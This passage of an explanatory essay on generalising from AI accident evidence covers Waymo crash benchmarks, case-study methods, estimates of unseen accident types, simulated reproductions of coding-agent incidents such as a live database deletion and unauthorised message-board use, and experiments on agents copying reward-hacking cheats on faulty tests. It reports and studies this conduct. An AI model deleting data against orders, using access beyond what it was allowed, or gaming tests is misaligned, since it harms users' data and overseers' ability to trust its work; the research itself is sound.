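| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

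Waymo is clearly safer than the benchmark in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes. The Atlanta record is compatible with a rate higher than the human one. Austin is borderline, because its upper limit is below the benchmark only under the rule of three, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The more common two-sided interval replaces the 3 with 3.7, which would raise Austin's limit to about the benchmark.

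### Which human drivers to compare with

A crash rate needs to be compared with a human benchmark, and the choice of benchmark affects the result. Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage for the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, so Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the one for Phoenix.

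Waymo also raises the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

A subtler error is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash rate would make a driverless fleet look much worse.

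Some people would prefer a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for all drivers and for drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

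Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, those with driverless vehicles were less likely to injure someone, and empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of that difference. Part of Waymo's lower injury rate may therefore be due to empty seats rather than better driving.

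### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas about half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. The researchers therefore coded each narrative for whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met or might have met this standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

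Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The Poisson interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6.

The numerator also depends on coding. Jang had a language model apply a similar standard, and it classified 27% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be 61% below the human rate, so this disagreement between coders matters much less than it might have.

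The results for individual cities differ more. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and IIHS counted only the human crashes that people actually reported, not all those they should have reported, which understates the human rate. For injury crashes in all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%.

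### Crash reports without miles

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers also judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox were reportable, but they could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the missing miles for the whole US industry. NHTSA recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. From industry reports and Waymo's market share, they estimated that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the incident rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. Using one or the other would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

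A change in the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. IIHS notes that an amendment in 2025 raised the damage threshold, so companies no longer had to report some minor incidents. The amendment would explain the whole decline if it cut the year's reports by 42%, or by 21% under the lowest mileage estimate. Cuts of this size are conceivable, because in 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Mengesha and colleagues assigned a 91% probability to "mitigating", but they allowed the crash counts to be off by only about 10%.

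The accidents and the miles must also come from the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of incidents in the AIID by autonomous miles driven in California and got 1.67 per million miles, compared with its figure of 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software faults, so the paper advises caution about the comparison.

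Jang avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. These comparisons cover every company that files reports, but they can't establish whether driverless vehicles crash less often overall. A type of crash can also become a smaller share because other types have become more common.

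Even the mix can be misleading if companies fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched for "None" would get 455 Waymo crashes and one other, and might take them for the whole industry. Towing is a poor measure of severity because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted a crash as serious if any vehicle was towed, serious crashes while backing up appeared about 10 times as common among driverless vehicles. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no such crashes remained.

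Crash reports can sometimes provide a substitute for mileage. If how often a car is hit from behind depends mainly on how much it drives, the number of times driverless cars are hit this way can stand in for their mileage. In serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were hit. The figure for human drivers is 1, because each rear-end crash between them has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. The IIHS study had Waymo's mileage, so its results can be used to check this ratio. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, which implies a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15. The two results are close, although both come largely from the same crash reports.

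The same idea could help with the hypothetical deletions. Suppose that 20 of the 30 involved agent A and 10 involved agent B, and that nobody knows how many sessions each had. If users of the two agents posted equal numbers of complaints about internet outages during a session, the agents probably had similar amounts of use, which would mean A deleted data about twice as often as B. This works only if outages affected both groups of users equally and both groups are equally inclined to report problems. Even then, because of chance alone, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 5.

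## Generalising beyond the cases

Few accident studies have exposure data, so few can estimate a failure rate, but they can still support general conclusions of another kind. Robert Yin, who wrote a standard textbook on case studies, distinguishes between statistical generalization, which goes from a sample to a population, and analytic generalization, which goes from a case to a theory. In extracts on BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, Yin compares a case study to a laboratory experiment. Researchers run an experiment to test an idea that also applies elsewhere, not to sample from all experiments.

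In analytic generalization, the researcher first shows how a case bears on a theory, then uses the theory to identify other situations where similar events might happen. In the hypothetical case where a user approved every command and still lost the customer records, the theory could be that approval steps don't protect data if the prompt hides what a command will do. The researcher could then look for the same problem in a payments agent whose prompt shows only the name of a batch of transfers. *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization* points out that researchers can generalize in this way only to cases within the theory's scope, which here excludes a prompt that lists every payment.

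A statistical conclusion from the same corpus would be that about 70% of all data deletions by coding agents involve excess access. Supporting that conclusion would require something close to a random sample of deletions, and public reports are not such a sample.

### One case against a rule

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) disputes the common view that nobody can generalise from a single case. The clearest exception is that one case can refute a claim that something never happens. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", and the Replit deletion refutes "an agent won't alter a live database if its user has told it to change nothing". A hundred sessions in which agents obeyed would not make that claim true, though they would be relevant to the weaker claim that agents rarely do this.

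A case has to be accurate enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, and could not confirm 7. The other two, including the deleted Swedish television season, conflicted with their sources. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model name. A case with such an error can still disprove a claim that something can't happen, but a wrong model name would matter if the claim were that one particular model never deletes data.

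Some cases provide stronger evidence because of where they occurred. Flyvbjerg describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents were causing brain damage in workers. It chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules, reasoning that any damage found there would probably also exist at less careful workplaces. This was a least-likely case, where the theory was unlikely to hold. In a most-likely case, the theory should hold easily, so its failure is strong evidence against it.

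*Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) explains how the result of a case study should change our estimate of a theory's scope. A theory that succeeds in a least-likely case probably applies more widely than people thought, and one that fails in a most-likely case probably applies more narrowly. Success in a most-likely case or failure in a least-likely one should change the estimate little.

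A deletion at a careful company can be stronger evidence of a general problem than one at a careless company. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two hypotheses: uninformative prompts lead to deletions at all kinds of company, or only at careless ones. A deletion at a careless company is equally likely under both, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at 1 to 1. If a deletion at the most careful company has a probability of 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.02 under the second, finding one there changes the odds to 15 to 1 in favour of the first.

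Researchers can easily misjudge which cases are hard. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study whether rational planning could withstand political power. Planning was unusually strong there, so if political power overrode it in Aalborg, the same would probably happen anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the local business lobby was also much stronger than elsewhere, which made the result weaker evidence about other cities. Similarly, a deletion at the company with the best safeguards would be less surprising than it looked if that company also ran a hundred times as many agent sessions as its competitors.

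### Causes are harder

In *Small N's and big conclusions*, Lieberson (1991) objects to inferring causes by comparing a few cases. Under the usual methods, which go back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, a circumstance counts as the cause if it is the only one that several accidents share, or the only difference between an accident and an uneventful session.

Suppose two hypothetical sessions used the same agent for the same task. The one without an approval step ended in a deletion, and the one with approval did not. To conclude that approval saved the data, the researcher needs all four of the assumptions that Lieberson lists:

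- The outcome doesn't depend on chance. If the agent deletes data in 40% of runs whatever the settings, a pair of sessions will show this pattern 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6).
- The records contain no errors, for example about which session had the approval step.
- Deletions have only one cause. Otherwise, an unnoticed difference between the sessions could explain the result.
- Causes don't interact. An approval step that works only when the prompt shows the danger would break this assumption.

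Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, adds that these methods can wrongly eliminate a real cause because they reject it after a single exception. Geddes found several Latin American countries that suffered military defeats without a revolution. Sekhon argues that her data still support Skocpol's theory if foreign pressure makes revolution more likely without guaranteeing it. Coding agents are at least as unpredictable as revolutions, so a study that rejected every suspected cause with an exception would soon reject them all.

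Flyvbjerg and Lieberson can both be right, because refuting a universal claim requires only one of the four assumptions, that the records are accurate. Reconstructing one accident from its logs also avoids some of the problem, since the evidence comes from many traces within the case. But showing how approval failed in one accident doesn't establish its average effect. Bennett recommends asking under what conditions a mechanism helps, does nothing or does harm. He calls the answers contingent generalizations, because they apply only to cases that share certain features.

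### Kinds of accident the corpus has missed

A small corpus can easily lack whole types of accident. If a type makes up 5% of all accidents, the chance that it is absent from 30 random ones is

0.95³⁰ = 0.21, or 21%

A random sample of 30 accidents has a 74% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of all accidents. For a type that makes up 5%, a sample needs 59 accidents to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

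The corpus itself contains evidence about how much is missing. Suppose coders sort the 30 hypothetical accidents into 12 types. Six types occur once, three occur twice, and the other three account for the remaining 18 accidents. The Good–Turing formula, which Chao and colleagues (2017) trace to cryptography, estimates

chance that the next accident is of a new type = types seen once ÷ number of accidents = 6 ÷ 30 = 20%

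This works because each accident in the corpus can be treated in turn as a new one and compared with the other 29. Six of the 30 are of a type that does not appear among the others. The resulting estimate of 20% is rough, with an approximate 95% interval from zero to 41%.

Ecologists use the same information to estimate how many species they have missed. Their formula, known as Chao1, is

total types ≥ types seen + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

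where *n* is the number of accidents. This gives 12 + (29 ÷ 30) × 36 ÷ 6 = 17.8, so there are probably at least 18 types, six of them missing from the corpus. *Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness* shows that the formula gives a lower bound. It would be about right if all types were equally common, and the more their frequencies differ, the more types it tends to miss. When many species are almost undetectable, *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness* prefers an accurate lower bound to an inaccurate estimate of the total.

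Both results depend heavily on the codebook. If the coders split one of the three pairs into two types, there would be 13 types, eight seen once and two seen twice. The chance of a new type would rise to 27% and the minimum number of types to about 28.

The formulas also hold only if the 30 accidents are independent random draws from all accidents and the next one comes from the same population. Public reports aren't sampled this way, so at best the results describe the types of accident that people report.

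Wang, Alam and colleagues classified the 199 incidents in their catalog by setting and root cause. They found 38 combinations, of which 14 appeared once and six appeared twice, and they call 38 a lower bound. By the Good–Turing estimate, there is a 7% chance that the next incident will be a new combination. By the Chao1 estimate, there are at least 54 combinations in total, and ten settings and nine root causes allow at most 90.

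Qualitative researchers often stop collecting material at "saturation", when new cases no longer add anything to their categories. This is a sensible way to budget time, but a run of cases without new types is weaker evidence than it seems. After ten accidents in a row of familiar types, the chance that the next one is new could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for clean test records. Broad categories also make saturation come sooner. A codebook with only "agent error", "user error" and "other" might reach it after five accidents. Researchers who interpret interviews usually use the term in a richer sense, to mean that new interviews have stopped changing their understanding, and the two formulas can't test that.

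### When the models change

AI systems change in the time it takes to collect more accidents. If the 30 hypothetical accidents happened at a steady pace over 18 months, and developers replaced their models every six months, only about ten would involve the latest models. Waiting another 18 months would double the corpus to 60, but still only about ten would involve the models then in use.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as simulations and ran newer models in them. In 51 of 108 simulations, none of the five recent models repeated the reported harm, but in 23 of those 51, an older or weaker model did. One of the 23 recreated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency, which the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated. An accident study that recorded this transfer would be accurate but a poor guide to what current agents do with money.

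A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models in the same 63 simulations. This lower rate may not extend to the remaining 45 simulations. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them, and a setup error excluded 15.

Some conclusions should last longer than others. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. Using the same database for testing and live use was dangerous with several models, so advice to separate the two will probably still apply after those models are replaced. But the five models were available at about the same time, so the 2% is weak evidence of how much later models will differ. New abilities can also bring new kinds of accident. A study should therefore state which models and dates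 its conclusions cover.

### The worst accident so far

The largest recorded loss is a poor estimate of the largest possible one if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events are far bigger than the rest. Suppose every accident costs at least $1,000, and doubling a loss threshold halves the number of accidents that reach it. In half of random samples of 30 accidents, the worst loss would be under about $44,000. One accident in 1,000 would cost at least $1 million, but a sample of 30 would have a 97% chance of containing no loss that large.

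If the next 30 accidents come from the same distribution as the first 30, there is a 50% chance that at least one will exceed the worst of the first 30, whatever the distribution. How far it exceeds the old record does depend on the distribution. For something like human height, the new record would be only slightly higher. For these heavy-tailed losses, half of the accidents that broke the record would at least double it, and one in ten would be at least ten times as large.

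Nobody has enough data to know how likely very large losses from AI agents are, but recorded losses already vary widely. The $441,000 transfer was about 14,000 times as large as the $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator. Losses also have limits, since a company can't lose more data than it has. Asking what an agent could access is therefore often more useful than extrapolating from past losses. An agent with a password to every customer's database could delete all of them, even if the worst deletion on record affected only one.

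Collecting more cases may not solve the problem of generalising, because the most extreme events may never be recorded. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that people might be unable to detect the most severe losses of control, trace them to an AI system, or recover from them.

### Turning a case into a test

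An accident report usually contains a causal claim, such as "the agent deleted the data because the test and live databases were the same". Wang, Alam and colleagues make such claims testable by splitting them into five parts. For the Replit deletion, these are:

| Part | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | A code repository under an order to change nothing |
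| Hazard | The tests use the live database |
| Action | The agent runs the tests |
| Harm | The database loses its live records |

They then build a second version that lacks only the hazard. In this case, the tests use a temporary database. If *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard, the claim is that

probability of *h* when the experimenter includes *H* − probability of *h* when the experimenter removes *H* > 0

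In the Replit simulation, models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it. A program checked the database after each run, so the result didn't depend on what the agent said it had done. This supports the reported cause but doesn't prove what happened inside Replit's system in 2025.

Across 108 simulations of 96 incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the simulations, but this measure is lenient because one harmful run was enough to count. The figure also includes the 23 simulations that needed an older or weaker model, and 16 that worked only after changes such as giving the agent more turns. By a stricter test, the difference between runs with and without the hazard was statistically significant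 in 32 simulations (30%). Most simulations had only three runs per model, so a real but modest effect could easily have missed that threshold.

Failing to reproduce an accident in simulation doesn't refute the report. Twelve simulations never produced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what led the agent to the harmful step. Rebuilding an incident also involves judgment. When another model independently rebuilt 11 incidents, only six of its versions matched the first ones on whether the harm recurred.

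Simulations can also test remedies, including the approval steps that 24 of the 30 hypothetical accidents lacked. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm in 135 runs. But this user approved only actions that the task called for and never clicked "approve" out of habit, so the result shows what approval can do with an attentive user. Confirmation also reduced task completion for one model, GPT-5.6-luna, which completed its task in 7 of 27 runs (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense.

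Another test examined the case in which agents running on OpenAI's models had used a message board without approval. Wang, Alam and colleagues gave 70 Claude agents separate workspaces and left half of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. Agents that had their key never opened the board, which fits the earlier finding that agents mostly discussed tasks they couldn't solve. The simulation covers only the use of the board, because an offline test could not recreate the original agents' later break-in at another company.

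### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some experiments test a general mechanism instead of rebuilding one accident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Vaid committed to the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment before running it, which guards against picking a favorable analysis afterward.

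Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually including whether the system had accepted it.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a problem that tempts one agent probably also tempts its teammates. Another experiment avoided that by planting the cheats in the record:

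| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid could also change one detail at a time, which researchers cannot do with a collection of accident reports. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had overturned the acceptance. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated. A company that rejected bad work but left it visible would therefore not have solved the problem.

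The results also have clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating spread to 30% of agents on one problem, but on a second problem no agent copied it in 3,055 submissions. The effect carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation, where agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

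The total of 20,111 agents makes the study look broader than it is. The study counts agents again in every round, so 2,292 agents in the networks account for 9,167 of the total. About 80% of the total used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. More agents of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show whether cheating spreads in other kinds of work, such as accounting. The finding is what Bennett calls a contingent generalization: some models copy cheating when they see it in shared work and an honest solution can't pass.

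### From a laboratory rate to deployment

A laboratory rate applies to the conditions that the experimenter created. To estimate a rate in ordinary use, researchers also need to know how often those conditions arise. For a hazard such as the shared database, roughly,

accidents per session = share of sessions with the hazard × chance of harm when it is present

The simulations measure how often agents cause harm when the hazard is present, but not how often real sessions contain the hazard. If agents cause harm 25% of the time when the hazard is present, and one real session in 1,000 contains it, there will be 25 accidents per 100,000 sessions. If only one session in 10,000 contains it, there will be 2.5.

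Estimating how much cheating would spread in real teams requires knowing how often agents see an accepted cheat. In Vaid's experiment, gpt-5.6-terra cheated 17% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 58% when it contained one. If 1% of agents in real teams saw an accepted cheat, the overall cheating rate would be 17.4%, barely higher than if none did. If half of them did, it would be 37.5%. Both figures apply only to tasks where an honest solution fails. If 2% of real tasks were like that, agents would cheat on about 0.35% of all tasks in the first case and 0.75% in the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and leaves open how often one arises in deployment.

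Even the chance of harm under the same conditions may differ outside the laboratory. Wang, Alam and colleagues ran ten of their simulations in two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code. In the Replit simulation, both tools asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each. In another, where documents were stored in iCloud and the computer held only empty placeholders, both destroyed the files every time. The overall totals were close to those from the researchers' own test software, but the comparison covers only these ten simulations and two models.

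The direction of an effect often generalises better than its size. If removing a hazard prevents harm in five models, it will probably help in similar products, even if the 18% to 33% range does not apply there. Evidence from several settings makes this prediction more credible, as does a mechanism that doesn't depend on the details of the test.

Realistic tests are scarcest for the most serious risks. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control over AI, such as deception and self-replication. None scored high on external validity, meaning how well results apply outside the test. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which were already out of date. Uuk and colleagues also chose the studies partly for their influence, so they don't represent all research on the subject. For the most dangerous abilities, a responsible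 experiment may never be realistic enough to score high. Researchers can safely let an agent wipe a disposable database, but it would be irresponsible to have one copy itself across the real internet to test whether anyone could stop it.
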